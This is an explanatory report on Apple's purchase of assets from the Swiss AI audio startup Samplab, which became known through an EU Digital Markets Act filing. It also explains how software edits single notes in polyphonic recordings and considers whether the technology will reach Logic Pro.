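# Apple's purchase of Samplab assets and the EU filing that revealed it

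## What Apple bought from Samplab and how it became known

Samplab was a small Swiss company that sold software for changing individual notes in recorded music. On 19 October 2026, the European Commission added an entry about the company to a public web list. The press learned from the entry that Apple had agreed in June to buy certain Samplab assets and offer jobs to some of its staff. Four days after the entry appeared, neither company had commented publicly, according to *Das KI-Audio-Unternehmen Samplab wurde von Apple übernommen* (2026), a report on the Swiss business site Moneycab.

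Some terms from EU law and from music production come up throughout:

- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU regulation of 2022 that places special duties on the largest digital platforms.
- A gatekeeper is a company the Commission has designated under the DMA because businesses depend on its platforms to reach users. The Commission designated Apple on 5 September 2023 for iOS, the App Store and Safari, and on 29 April 2024 for iPadOS, according to Apple's *European Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, a page on the company's website.
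- The list of acquisitions is the Commission's public web list of deals that gatekeepers have reported under Article 14 of the DMA.
- In an asset purchase the buyer takes chosen things a company owns, such as code or patents, while the company itself stays with its owners.
- An acqui-hire is a deal whose main purpose is to hire a company's staff, often with a purchase or licence of its technology.
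- A digital audio workstation (DAW) is a program for recording, editing and mixing music. Apple's Logic Pro is one.
- MIDI is a format that stores music as instructions (which note, when, how loud) and not as sound.
- Polyphonic audio is a recording in which several notes sound at once.

### The company

Manuel Fritsche and Gian-Marco Hutter founded Samplab in 2020. According to *Samplab*, a company profile on the music-software shop MuseHub, the company started in Zurich and aimed to make AI tools that make it easier to work with samples, the short pieces of recorded sound producers use to build tracks. Customers could run the software on its own or as a plugin inside a digital audio workstation (DAW). Samplab's product page, *The ultimate audio editor for musicians*, offered a free version limited to ten seconds of mono audio per file and two paid plans, billed monthly or yearly.

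By the time of the deal, the company's legal seat was outside Zurich. OnlineInfo.ch's *Samplab GmbH* (2026), an unofficial printout of Swiss commercial-register data as of 16 June 2026, gives an address in Altstätten, a town in the canton of St. Gallen (not Altstetten, the Zurich district). The company was a GmbH (limited-liability company) with capital of 20,000 Swiss francs, the legal minimum. The printout lists only Fritsche, as partner and chair of the management, and Hutter, as partner and managing director. Each could sign for the company alone.

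The register names all the partners of a Swiss GmbH, who are its owners, so that short list also shows that no outside investor held a registered share in mid-June 2026. Any early backer had either put in money without taking a share or had left by then.

The number of employees is much less certain. 杨 (2026), in *苹果收购 AI 音频编辑公司 Samplab*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that Samplab is believed to have had no more than ten employees, and that LinkedIn profiles suggest there may have been only the two founders. LinkedIn is an unreliable way to count staff because it misses people without profiles and includes former employees who never updated theirs. Any number from two to ten is consistent with what is known.

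### The entry and the headlines

Mendes (2026), in *Apple acquires AI startup that lets musicians rework recorded music*, quoted the opening of the entry on the day it appeared. An Apple subsidiary, not named in the opening sentence, "will acquire certain assets of Samplab GmbH", and Apple will "offer employment to and hire certain Samplab employees".

This wording describes a purchase of assets, not of the company itself. In an asset purchase, the buyer takes only the items on an agreed list, whereas someone who buys all of a company's shares gets everything that comes with it, including contracts, debts and any lawsuits. "Certain assets" could mean a single patent or everything of value that Samplab owned except its bank account.

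"Will acquire" describes an intention and does not show that Apple completed the purchase. Similarly, "offer employment to and hire" does not show that anybody took a job.

Most headlines were less precise than this. On 19 October, MacRumors' *Apple Buys AI Audio Editing App Samplab* (2026) described the purchase of some assets as the purchase of an app, and AppleInsider's *AI audio firm Samplab acquired by Apple to boost Logic Pro* (2026) described it as the purchase of a firm. The AppleInsider headline also stated a motive, which the site's own summary of the article called only "likely".

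Several outlets contradicted themselves on a single page. Belfiore's *Apple rachète Samplab, l'app d'édition audio dopée à l'IA* (2026) describes Apple as buying Samplab in its title, but as taking over part of the assets and offering jobs to part of the staff in its summary. Likewise, IBTimes UK's *Apple Acquires Samplab's AI Audio App* (2026) has a subheading about acquired assets and hired staff. Mendes used "acquires" in the title for search engines and "strikes deal with" in the headline on the page. Levytam's *Apple Acquires Assets From AI Music Editing Startup Samplab* (2026) was one of the few headlines to match the entry.

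Having several reports adds little to the evidence, because they all trace back to the same entry on the Commission's list. Moneycab and 杨 both credit AppleInsider, while Kolacz (2026), in *Apple przejęło Samplab, aplikację do edycji dźwięku z AI*, credits MacRumors. Small changes were also introduced in the retelling. For example, Kolacz wrote that Apple had hired certain employees, but the entry records only a plan to hire them.

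"Acqui-hire" would be a better label than "acquisition" if Apple mainly wanted Samplab's people rather than its technology, but Apple has not said which it wanted. Press usage doesn't settle the question. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»*, wrote that Apple's deal with the audio startup Huxe, which let Apple license its technology and make job offers there, was not really a takeover. Less than a month later, the same journalist used the German verb for "takes over" in a headline about Samplab.

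### From June to October

That later article, *Apple übernimmt «Ascend.io» und Schweizer KI-Audio-Startup «Samplab»* (Rechsteiner, 2026), appeared on the Swiss Apple site macprime on 3 November. It gives the fullest account of the order of events and is the only one of these reports to cover the refunds and the change of name.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Reported date of the deal | Rechsteiner |
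| Late June | Samplab announces that it will close the service, and refunds the time left on annual subscriptions | Rechsteiner |
| Early July | The company becomes Quitten GmbH, held by the two founders | Rechsteiner |
| 17 September | The service ends | Rechsteiner, Kolacz |
| 19 October | The Commission adds the entry to its list | Mendes |
| By 20 October | samplab.com redirects to Apple's website | Kolacz |

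Within about two weeks of the reported date of the deal, Samplab told its customers that the service would end in a little under three months. The press learned of Apple's part in the closure long after that announcement.

The refunds are consistent with an asset purchase. Samplab paid them, which suggests that it had kept its contracts with subscribers. If Apple had bought the company's shares, it would have owned a company that still owed its customers several months of service.

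The change of name is the clearest sign that Apple bought assets from Samplab GmbH rather than the company itself. The legal entity continued under a new name (*Quitten* is German for quinces) with the same two owners, its founders.

The company gave up its name within weeks, and its web address then began to lead to Apple. A seller that parts with its brand normally has to stop trading under it, so the simplest explanation is that the name and domain were among the assets. But nobody has confirmed what the purchase included, and two founders who were closing their product might have wanted a new name anyway. The redirect does make it likely that the deal went through in some form, which the future tense of the entry leaves open.

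### What happened on 17 June

Rechsteiner wrote only that the deal is said to have come about on 17 June. Mendes wrote of a deal struck in June, and MacRumors of an acquisition in June. The three may be describing different events, because the signing of the agreement, Apple's report to the Commission and the transfer of the assets need not happen on the same day.

Two earlier Apple entries suggest that the date is when Apple reported the deal to the Commission. Apple notified the Commission about Play, a tool for designing app prototypes, in February 2026, and the listing went up in late June, after what iPhone in Canada's *Apple Acquires One of the Best App Design Tools Ever Made* (2026) described as a mandatory four-month wait. Apple informed the EU about SigScalr, a company whose software analyses the logs of large computer systems, in March, and the Commission published the notice on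 13 July, according to MacRumors' *Apple Acquiring SigScalr* (2026). Both outlets took the earlier date as when Apple told the Commission.

These are still journalists' readings of the same list, so they could share a mistake. The timing of publication is better evidence. Four months from 17 June 2026 is Saturday 17 October, and the Samplab entry appeared the following Monday. If the Commission holds an entry back for a fixed time, it would more naturally count from the day it received the report than from the day two companies signed a private contract.

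The company's name in the entry is further evidence of when the text was written. Samplab GmbH had become Quitten GmbH more than three months before 19 October, but the entry uses the old name and describes the purchase as still to come. Both details are consistent with a text from June that the Commission published unchanged in October.

Apple most probably reported the deal on 17 June, and signed it that day or earlier. The date the assets changed hands is unknown. The wording of the entry puts the transfer after the report, and the redirect suggests that at least part of the transfer had happened by 20 October.

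### What the companies have not disclosed

The price is not public. Kolacz and Rechsteiner both note this, and Rechsteiner adds that it is usual for Apple's purchases. The register lists 20,000 francs of capital, but that is the amount Swiss law required the partners to put in and doesn't indicate what the software was worth to a buyer.

There is also no public inventory of the assets. A company of this kind would typically own its name, web address, source code, trained machine-learning models, any patents it had filed, and perhaps the recordings used to train the models. If Apple bought the code and models, its engineers could start from a working product, whereas patents alone would give them the right to use certain methods but leave them to build the software themselves.

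The least certain part of the deal is who joined Apple. Apple has not disclosed how many people it made offers to or how many accepted, and the founders have not said publicly where they work now. If the LinkedIn profiles are right and Samplab had no staff beyond Fritsche and Hutter, the "certain employees" in the entry can only be one or both of them. Their ownership of Quitten GmbH does not rule this out, since they could hold shares in a dormant company while working for Apple. If Samplab had closer to ten people, Apple may have hired engineers but not the founders.

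## How Samplab's software could change one note in a recording

Samplab's main product was a note editor that let users change the pitch, timing or length of one note in a recording without altering the others. A producer could turn a recorded C major piano chord into C minor by lowering the E to E flat, and the chord would still sound like the same piano in the same room.

A digital audio file is a list of numbers, typically 44,100 for each second, each giving the position of the sound wave at one instant. When two notes sound together, their waves add up, and the file stores only the sum. Changing one note is hard because a program first has to estimate how much of the sum came from that note.

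Three other operations are easy to confuse with note editing:

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting a whole recording | A recording and an interval | The recording with every note moved by that interval |
| Transcription | A recording | A list of notes, usually as MIDI |
| Stem separation | A finished mix | Several recordings, such as vocals, drums and bass |
| Note editing | A recording and a change to one note | A recording in which only that note differs |

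Shifting the pitch of a whole recording can turn a C major chord into D major or F major, but never into C minor, because the distances between the notes stay the same. Transcription to MIDI discards the original sound, so a musician has to play the notes on another instrument to hear them. Stem separation keeps the sound but leaves all the notes of a piano chord together in one stem. A note editor needs the list of notes that transcription produces, and it also has to split the sound much more finely than stem separation does.

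### From the free plugin to the last version

The first Samplab plugin was free and came out by August 2021. Synthtopia, a music-technology news site, printed the developers' account of how it worked. The user dragged an audio file into the plugin, which sent it to Samplab's server. The server returned the notes as separate sounds, together with a MIDI file that the user dragged onto a track in the DAW. The plugin then behaved like a virtual instrument (a program that turns MIDI into sound), except that its sounds were pieces of the user's recording. Rintoul (2021), a user on the forum of the DAW Cakewalk, described the same steps and pointed out that the editing happened in the DAW's ordinary MIDI editor rather than in the plugin.

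This version could handle at most 127 notes per sample. Samplab gave no reason for the limit, but it may come from the MIDI format. Each MIDI note has a pitch and a "velocity", a number from 1 to 127 that normally records how hard the player struck the key. Samplab wrote in its feature list for a later version that its sampler spread the notes of a recording "across the velocity range". If the first plugin did the same, it used the velocity to choose which piece of sound to play and the pitch to set how high to play it, which would limit it to 127 pieces.

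Samplab followed the plugin with a desktop program in January 2022. *Samplab AI-Powered Sample Editor Is Now On Desktop* (Nugent, 2022) lists its new features as key detection, automatic matching of key and tempo, longer notes, and control over the volume and starting point of each note. Samplab also introduced its first paid plan with the program.

Samplab 2, released in January 2023, moved the editing into the plugin itself. According to Rekkerd, another music-software news site, it also added stem separation, the editing of drum hits, and work on several samples at once. Sandzer-Bell (2023), in *Samplab 2*, goes through the steps a user took:

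1. Drag an audio file onto the window. The program displayed its tempo and key and offered to split it into four stems (instrumental, drums, bass and vocals).
2. Accept or change these settings, after which the program uploaded the file. The result came back almost at once.
3. Drag notes up, down or sideways on a piano roll, a grid with pitch on one axis and time on the other. By default the notes snapped to the chosen key, and the user could switch this off to reach all twelve.
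4. Export the result as audio, or export the notes as MIDI.

The last version also let users edit whole chords. It displayed the chord progression, and users could replace, stretch, shorten, split or merge the chords. Samplab advertised that edited chords stayed in key.

| Version | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| First plugin, 2021 | Short samples, up to 127 notes | None |
| Desktop, January 2022 | 10 seconds, mono | $7.99 a month: 100 seconds, stereo |
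| Samplab 2, January 2023 | 10 seconds | $9.99 a month: any length within fair use, stereo |
| Last version, 2026 | 10 seconds, mono | Premium: any length within fair use, stereo. Complete: the same plus the Resynthesizer |

Samplab released the Resynthesizer, a separate plugin, in June 2025, according to Bedroom Producers Blog's *Samplab releases Resynthesizer AI-Powered Sample Rebuilder* (2025). According to Schmahl, on the site Gearnews, it analysed a sample, split the sound into harmonic and percussive parts, and rebuilt it as a synthesizer sound playable over several octaves. It could also blend two samples into a new sound, but it did not edit the notes of a recording. The product page, Samplab's *Resynthesizer*, advertised that the AI ran on the user's device and offered both a perpetual licence and a subscription.

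The note editor, by contrast, always depended on Samplab's servers. In early versions and in Samplab 2, users could edit a file offline once the server had analysed it, but each new file needed a connection. When the service ended in September 2026, installed copies of the plugin could therefore no longer open new recordings for note editing.

### What Samplab disclosed about its method

The founders described their method only in general terms. In Venture's *Effortless music creation*, an interview for a Swiss startup competition, they said the core of the product was an audio editing algorithm "based on Machine Learning" that could edit each note in any audio file. In the MIDI Association's *Designing AI VSTs for Generative Audio Workstations*, Hutter said the two founders had met while studying electrical engineering and specialised in machine learning during their master's degrees. Fritsche's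 research helped them win a Swiss government grant for turning academic projects into businesses, and the grant let them develop the technology while a university employed them. Hutter also said the product needed a server because their model could not run on a user's computer in a reasonable time.

Neither founder appears to have published a patent or paper on editing audio. A Manuel Fritsche co-wrote *Frequency Separation for Real-World Super-Resolution* (2019), about making low-resolution photographs sharper, but nothing public confirms that he is the Samplab founder. The paper's method handles an image's coarse content, which the low-resolution version still determines, separately from its fine detail, which a neural network has to invent.

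Published note editors usually work in five steps. They compute a spectrogram, detect the notes, divide the sound among the notes, shift the note that the user has moved, and add everything back together. Samplab's own statements cover these steps unevenly:

| Step | What Samplab disclosed |
|---|---|
| Spectrogram | Nothing |
| Detecting notes | The server produced a MIDI file of them |
| Dividing the sound | The server returned the notes separately, but Samplab did not explain how it separated them |
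| Shifting a note | The plugin played the edited notes, by a method Samplab did not describe |
| Adding everything together | With no edits, the result "should sound the same as the original audio" |

If users could move notes offline, the shifting ran on their own computers, and the large model on the server did the detection and separation. Detection alone can take very little computing power, as Spotify's free transcription tool (described below) shows. Samplab therefore most likely needed a server for separation, although its detector may also have been much larger than Spotify's.

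The rest of the method is inferred from published research. Samplab could have used a neural network that produced each note's sound directly, without an explicit spectrogram or an explicit division of the energy between notes. Such a network would still have had to solve the problem described below, because two notes can put energy at the same frequency.

### How a program separates and moves a note

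The fullest public description of note editing comes from Melodyne, a program by the Munich company Celemony. Early versions could edit only a single voice, such as a solo singer. *Verfahren zur klangobjektorientierten Analyse und zur notenobjektorientierten Bearbeitung polyphoner Klangaufnahmen* (Neubäcker, 2009), a patent application by Melodyne's inventor, extended this to chords. The application goes back to a German filing of March 2008, and Celemony sold the feature as Direct Note Access. It uses this section's opening example, an E that becomes an E flat, and explains that earlier software could only move or stretch the chord as a whole.

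The program makes a spectrogram by cutting the recording into short overlapping slices and applying a Fourier transform to each one. The transform divides the sound into narrow frequency bands called bins and gives each bin a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle). Neubäcker suggests slices of 2,048 samples, or about 46 milliseconds, with a new one starting roughly every 10 milliseconds. At that slice length, the bins are about 21.5 Hz apart.

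**Detecting pitches.** A note on a string or wind instrument produces a wave at its basic frequency, called the fundamental, and weaker or stronger waves, called harmonics, at about two, three, four or more times that frequency. A three-note chord can easily show thirty peaks in the spectrogram, which the program has to group into three notes.

Neubäcker's method scores every possible pitch by adding up the energy at that frequency and at all its multiples, with less weight for the higher ones. The highest score marks the first note. The program follows that note forwards and backwards in time, and stops where the pitch jumps by more than 50 cents (half a semitone) between slices or the score drops below about a tenth of its starting value. It then removes half of the note's energy, looks for the next highest score, and repeats the process until about 10% of the total energy remains. It removes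 only half because removing all of it could make another note that shares some of the same harmonics impossible to find.

This procedure finds too many notes, so a later check discards those that are very weak and those that rise and fall exactly in step with a lower note and are therefore probably its harmonics.

Plucked and struck notes begin with a short burst of noise from the pick or hammer. Dividing this burst by frequency would smear it out in time, so the patent's method cuts it out first. If a note gets louder immediately after the burst, the program treats the burst as part of that note and later reattaches it to the start of the note. Otherwise, the program treats it as a drum hit.

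Neural networks now do much of this detection without hand-written rules. Spotify's *Meet Basic Pitch* describes a free tool from 2022 whose network detects where notes start, which notes are sounding, and how their pitch bends. The network has fewer than 17,000 parameters, uses under 20 megabytes of memory, and runs faster than real time on most modern computers. Basic Pitch transcribes a recording to MIDI but doesn't change the recording itself.

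For every bin in every slice, the program gives each note a share of the sound between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. A note's mask is the full set of its shares. In the patent, the share depends on how strong the note's harmonic is expected to be and how close it is to the bin's frequency. The simplest assumption is that the second harmonic is half as strong as the first, the third a third as strong, and so on. A program can do better with a model of the actual instrument. In *Training a Deep Neural Network via Policy Gradients for Blind Source Separation* (2021), Schulze, Leuschner and King had a network learn the typical strengths of an instrument's harmonics from the recording itself.

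The program multiplies each bin by the note's share, keeps the phase of the original recording, and converts the result back into a sound wave, which is its estimate of the note alone.

**Shifting the pitch.** An octave doubles the frequency and contains twelve equal semitones, so raising a note by n semitones multiplies its frequency by 2^(n/12). Playing the sound faster raises its pitch but also shortens it, so the program has to stretch it back to its original length. By this stage each sound contains a single pitch, so older techniques for solo voices work on it. *BERT-APC* (2025), a system for correcting singers' pitch, uses one called TD-PSOLA, which cuts the wave into pieces about one cycle long and puts them back at a different spacing. BERT-APC shifts the pitch of every slice of a note by the same amount, which preserves vibrato and slides.

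The patent's method subtracts the extracted note from the original recording and adds the shifted version. Anything the program did not assign to the note, such as breath or room noise, stays in the recording. *Sound-object oriented analysis and note-object oriented processing of polyphonic sound recordings*, the English-language version of the patent, states that the program needs to extract only the notes the user has changed.

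### An example with two notes

Suppose a recording contains C4 (middle C, 261.63 Hz) and the G4 above it (392.00 Hz), and the user drags the G up two semitones to A4. The ratio is 2^(2/12), or about 1.1225, and 392.00 × 1.1225 gives 440 Hz. The first harmonics of the three notes, in Hz, are:

| Harmonic | C4 | G4 (old note) | A4 (new note) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 261.6 | 392.0 | 440.0 |
| 2 | 523.3 | 784.0 | 880.0 |
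| 3 | 784.9 | 1,176.0 | 1,320.0 |
| 4 | 1,046.5 | 1,568.0 | 1,760.0 |

Most of these are easy to separate. The wave at 392 Hz can only come from the G, so the program moves all of it to 440 Hz. The wave at 523.3 Hz can only come from the C, so it stays. But the third harmonic of the C (784.9 Hz) and the second harmonic of the G (784.0 Hz) are only 0.9 Hz apart. The bins are 21.5 Hz apart, so both waves fall in the same one. Telling them apart by frequency would take a slice of more than a second, which is longer than most notes last.

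Suppose the program estimates the magnitudes as 1 for the C and 2 for the G, and both estimates are exactly right. The mask gives the C a share of 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and the G two thirds. The program leaves the C's third of the bin's content at 784 Hz and moves the G's two thirds to 880 Hz.

The trouble is that the bin does not always contain 3. Waves add up to the sum of their magnitudes only when their peaks line up. When the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other, they partly cancel. For a phase difference θ, the combined magnitude here is √(5 + 4 cos θ), which gives:

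| Phase difference | Magnitude in the bin | Left for the C (should be 1) | Moved with the G (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90° | 2.24 | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

So even with perfect estimates of both magnitudes, the program divides the mixture correctly only when the two waves are in step. Otherwise it also gets the phases wrong, because it gives both notes the mixture's phase. At 180°, the mixture has the phase of the stronger G, so the C's share is inverted.

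Because the two waves differ by 0.9 Hz, they drift in and out of step about once every 1.1 seconds. After the edit, the third harmonic of a held C would swell and fade by a factor of three (about 9.5 decibels) at that rate. This swelling was natural while the C and the G sounded together, but with the G gone, the harmonic should be steady. The second harmonic of the new A would pulse in the same way. On a long note, a listener might hear a slow wobble or a watery quality.

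A common variant squares the magnitudes before dividing, which changes the shares to one fifth and four fifths. The program still splits the sum without any information about how the parts' phases lined up. A better system also has to estimate those phases, for instance from each note's other harmonics or its sound just before the notes overlap.

Wrong magnitudes cause other faults. If the program gives the whole bin to the G, the C loses its third harmonic and sounds thinner, while the A's second harmonic, at 880 Hz, is too strong. If it gives the whole bin to the C, part of the old G remains faintly at 784 Hz, below the new note's second harmonic.

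Notes that sound good together tend to be the hardest to separate. Every second harmonic of the G falls close to a harmonic of the C, because their frequencies are in a ratio of almost exactly 3 to 2. When two notes are an octave apart, every harmonic of the upper note falls on a harmonic of the lower one. Spotify uses an octave, C3 and C4 on a piano, to explain why even transcription is difficult.

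### What users heard

The shares in each bin add up to 1, so if nobody moves a note, the errors cancel and the recording comes back intact. The errors become audible only when the user separates the notes. This fits what a Synthtopia reader found in the first plugin, which stored its slices in a folder on the user's Mac. The reader heard flaws in individual slices, but noticed them less when the slices played together and close to their original pitches. Sandzer-Bell likewise advised Samplab 2 users to make only small pitch changes.

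Magnetic Magazine's *samplab 2 review* (2023) reports good results with vocals, single-note synthesizer lines and many other leads. But on several acoustic guitar samples and other dense sounds, the edited notes had "severe formant-like artifacts" that made them almost unusable. Formants are resonances, such as those of a guitar's body or a singer's throat, that stay roughly in place when the note changes. A simple pitch shift moves them along with the note, so the guitar seems to change size. That could explain the artifacts, but so could bad masks, because strummed chords have many colliding harmonics. Bad masks seem more likely, because shifted formants would be at least as noticeable in a voice, and vocals came out well.

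Other faults came from note detection. Sandzer-Bell found that Samplab 2 sometimes put several recorded notes under one long MIDI note, so moving it to change one of them also moved the others and made them clash. Users could cut the MIDI note at the right moment and move only one part. He also found more wrong pitches in samples with heavy effects. He recommended the program for editing audio but not for producing MIDI to play on other instruments, because a note cut in the wrong place matters less when the original sound is still there.

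Stem separation could help with some collisions, because it would put a bass note and a vocal note in different stems before the program had to tell them apart. It would not help with a guitar and a piano, because Samplab put both in the instrumental stem. Neubäcker acknowledges a related limit of Melodyne in his application. When two instruments play the same pitch at the same time, the program normally treats them as one note.

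### How well current research systems do

Researchers have often made the problem easier by giving the program the score. Driedger, Grohganz and colleagues (2013) presented a framework that used score information to split a recording into the sounds of its notes. Oezer (2024) split piano tracks into notes to check, note by note, how well other programs had separated the piano from an orchestra. The method combined a score with nonnegative matrix factorization, which describes a spectrogram as a set of fixed spectra that get louder and softer over time.

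The most relevant recent system is NoteSep, from *On a Separate Note* (2026). It too receives the score, then uses a neural network to estimate the sound of each note. One test measured how well it recovered whole instruments from the four orchestral pieces in PHENICX-Anechoic, a dataset with a separate recording of each instrument. The measure, SI-SDR, compares the energy of the true sound with the energy of the error, after correcting for overall loudness. At 0 decibels the two are equal, and higher values are better.

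| System | Median SI-SDR (dB) | Median gain over the unprocessed mix (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| X-UMX (no score) | −4.78 | 4.25 |
| X-UMX with score | −4.79 | 5.12 |
| NoteGrab | −4.04 | 6.09 |
| NoteSep | −1.64 | 8.45 |

NoteSep is clearly the best of the four, but at −1.64 decibels, its error still has almost one and a half times the energy of the true sound. An orchestra is much harder to separate than the short loops Samplab's customers used, because a quiet instrument has to be recovered from under many louder ones. However, NoteSep starts with a list of the notes, while Samplab had to find them itself. NoteSep's scores therefore measure only how well it divides the sound, and a complete note editor would also make errors in detecting the notes.

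The same paper also tests editing, with 13,892 edits that change the loudness, timing, tuning or pitch of notes. For each edit, it compares the changed note, the sum of the unchanged notes and the final mix with the correct answer. This separates a badly edited note from damage to the rest of the performance, which a single score for the mix would not distinguish. Unlike the method in Melodyne's patent, the test builds the background by adding up the estimated notes instead of subtracting an estimate from the original recording, so mistakes in the unedited notes count too. For the finished edits, it uses a measure that includes a model of human hearing, because a tiny shift in a wave's timing can ruin an SI-SDR score yet be inaudible.

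To score an edit, researchers need to know what the correct result sounds like, and no musician can repeat a performance exactly with one note changed. *SMEBENCH* (2026) therefore edits MIDI files and synthesizes the music before and after the change. Its tuning test shifts every note of an instrument by a random amount of up to 50 cents in either direction and uses the in-tune version as the correct answer. Other edits shorten notes to 40% of the time until the next group of notes, extend them into the next group by 15%, or replace one instrument with another. The researchers applied volume changes to the finished audio because changing the volume in the MIDI data sounded poor.

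The exact notes in synthesized music are known, but the sound is cleaner than a recording of a real guitar in a room, so good scores on a benchmark like this would not guarantee good results on the samples that gave Samplab trouble. Samplab does not appear to have published scores on any public dataset, so the reviews are the best evidence of its quality.

### Samplab's competitors

Melodyne is the closest substitute apart from the tools built into Apple's Logic Pro. The prices below come from Sandzer-Bell's comparison of Samplab with three alternatives, published in January 2023 and last updated in October 2024.

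| Tool | Turns audio into MIDI | Edits notes inside the recording | Runs on | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samplab 2 (closed) | Yes | Yes | Samplab's servers | Free, or $9.99 a month |
| Melodyne 5 Editor | Yes | Yes | The user's computer | $499 |
| Basic Pitch | Yes | No | A web browser | Free |
| Ableton Live's converter | Yes | No | The user's computer | Included in the DAW |

Basic Pitch and Ableton Live can replace Samplab only for someone who wants to play the notes on a different instrument. A Synthtopia reader suggested Hit'n'Mix's RipX DeepAudio as an alternative that doesn't need a server.

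Reviewers disagreed about whether Samplab or Melodyne sounded better. MusicRadar considered the first Samplab plugin impressive but less sophisticated than Melodyne. Magnetic Magazine's reviewer preferred Samplab 2 for complex samples, where he thought Melodyne "fell apart", but he had used Melodyne years earlier as a studio intern, so his comparison may not hold for the current version. Samplab's website quoted the producer KSHMR, who called Samplab the only program that could change notes in polyphonic audio and still sound good. This is weak evidence because the company chose the testimonial.

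A Samplab subscription cost $9.99 a month, so a user could subscribe for more than four years before spending as much as the list price of Melodyne 5 Editor. Samplab was free for anyone working with loops of ten seconds or less.

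## Whether the technology is meant for Logic Pro

Most coverage linked the deal to Logic Pro or to GarageBand, Apple's free music program. AppleInsider thought Apple would probably extend Logic Pro's stem separation and let users edit single notes in chords. Kolacz wrote only that Apple might use the tools in one of the two programs, and Belfiore posed the idea as a question. Rechsteiner called Logic Pro the obvious candidate but described Apple's plans as open.

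The inference needs four premises:

1. Logic Pro cannot edit single notes in polyphonic audio.
2. The assets Apple bought would help it add that ability.
3. Apple tends to put the technology it buys into its products.
4. No other explanation fits the deal better.

There is good evidence for the gap in Logic Pro. It is less certain that Apple intends the technology to fill it, mainly because nobody outside the two companies knows what the assets were.

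### What Logic Pro can do with a recording

Logic Pro already has a note editor called Flex Pitch. According to Apple's *Logic Pro User Guide for Mac*, Flex Pitch displays the notes it finds in a recording as bars on a grid, much like Samplab's piano roll. Users drag a bar up or down to change the pitch, sideways to move the note, and by its edge to change the length. They can also cut a note in two or merge several into one. Six handles on each bar control vibrato, volume, fine tuning, formants, and pitch drift at the start and end of the note.

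Flex Pitch's automatic pitch correction works only on recordings of one note at a time, not on chords, according to the recording magazine Sound on Sound and Apple's older manual for Logic Pro X. Both sources describe this limit for automatic correction, not for dragging notes by hand. But both kinds of edit start from the notes that Flex Pitch has detected, so neither would work properly on a chord it cannot separate into notes.

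Stem Splitter arrived in 2024. It ran on the user's device and divided a mixed recording into drums, bass, vocals and everything else, according to RedShark News' *Big upgrades across Mac and iPad for Logic Pro*. Apple (2025) added stems for guitar and piano. The newest version can also split drums into kick, snare, hi-hat, toms, cymbals and other percussion.

This is already more than Samplab 2 offered in 2023, when it left guitar and piano in one instrumental stem. Samplab's website later advertised finer separation, as 杨 notes, so Apple may still have found its stem technology useful. But Apple had less to gain from better stems than from note editing, so they are a weaker reason for the purchase.

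Stem Splitter still outputs a piano chord as one piece of audio. Logic Pro's new drum option comes closest to splitting a single instrument into parts, but drums are easier to separate than the notes of a chord because a kick and a hi-hat sound very different.

Apple (2026) introduced the third tool, Chord ID, in January as a way to turn almost any audio or MIDI recording into a chord progression. According to MusicRadar's *Logic Pro 12.3 is here*, Apple improved it in version 12.3. The chords go onto Logic Pro's Chord track, which Session Players (AI accompanists that play bass, drums, keyboards or synthesizer) follow. If the user changes C major to C minor on that track, the accompanists play C minor but the original recording still contains C major, whereas Samplab's chord editor changed the recording itself.

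Apple released Logic Pro 13.0 on 5 November 2026, and it was still the newest version on 2 December. Apple's *Logic Pro for Mac release notes* don't list note editing for polyphonic recordings. The only changes they list to Flex Pitch and its companion for timing, Flex Time, are two small fixes. A new feature called "Poly Pitch" lets a musician slide between notes while playing a software instrument on an on-screen keyboard, but despite its name, it doesn't affect recorded audio. Two days before the release, Rechsteiner wrote that editing single notes in polyphonic audio would be new to Logic Pro, which suggests that earlier versions couldn't do it either.

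The feature's absence from 13.0 is weak evidence of Apple's intentions. Apple released 13.0 only 20 weeks after 17 June, the reported date of the deal, and had previewed the main features in October. A company would struggle to take over another firm's audio software, rebuild it and test it in that time.

### What Apple would have to build

If the assets include Samplab's code and trained models, Apple has a working note editor. It depended on a server because the model was too slow for users' own computers. Apple could run its own servers or make the model small and fast enough for a Mac or iPad.

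Moving it onto the device would take several steps:

1. Fit the model into memory. Samplab never published its size, but suppose it has 200 million parameters. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take up 800 megabytes. Rounding them to 8 bits cuts that to 200 megabytes, at some cost in accuracy.
2. Reduce the amount of calculation. Engineers can remove the connections that matter least, or train a smaller network to imitate the large one.
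3. Adapt the model to Apple's chips. Any operation that the graphics processor or the dedicated neural-network hardware handles badly needs a replacement.
4. Process long recordings in overlapping pieces, so that a five-minute song doesn't need thirty times the memory of a ten-second loop. The program then has to blend the pieces so that a note held across a join doesn't change there.
5. Test the edits again, because a shrunken model could play back an untouched recording perfectly and still ruin every edit.

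Running note editing on the user's device looks feasible. Stem Splitter has separated audio on Apple's own chips since 2024. Samplab advertised that its Resynthesizer also ran on the user's device, which is an easier task than note editing but gave the company some experience of working without a server. Samplab also had to support a wide range of Mac and Windows computers, while Apple can restrict a feature to recent hardware, as it does with Stem Splitter, which needs an M1 chip or later.

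Apple might also accept a note editor that runs on a server, since the new assistant in Logic Pro 13.0 may already rely on one. The assistant uses models from Apple and OpenAI to carry out typed or spoken requests, such as adding a compressor to the vocal track. Patrick (2026), in *Logic Pro’s November Update Adds an AI Assistant and Smarter Music Tools*, points out that Apple hasn't explained how much of this work happens in the cloud. Apple warns in its notes that usage limits may apply, which would make sense if each request costs it money.

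Samplab's plugin already ran inside Logic Pro. Flex Pitch has its own piano roll but can't find and separate the notes of a chord, so Apple mainly needs the part of Samplab's software that does this. If the assets don't include that part, Apple's engineers would have to build it themselves, perhaps with the founders' help.

Apple may also drop the project if the feature works well on some samples and badly on others, as Samplab 2 does.

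### What came of Apple's earlier music purchases

In 2002 Apple bought Emagic, the German company that made Logic, and the program became Logic Pro. That purchase is a poor guide to Apple's plans for Samplab's technology, because Emagic had an established professional program that Apple kept selling, while Samplab's product closed three months after the reported date of the deal.

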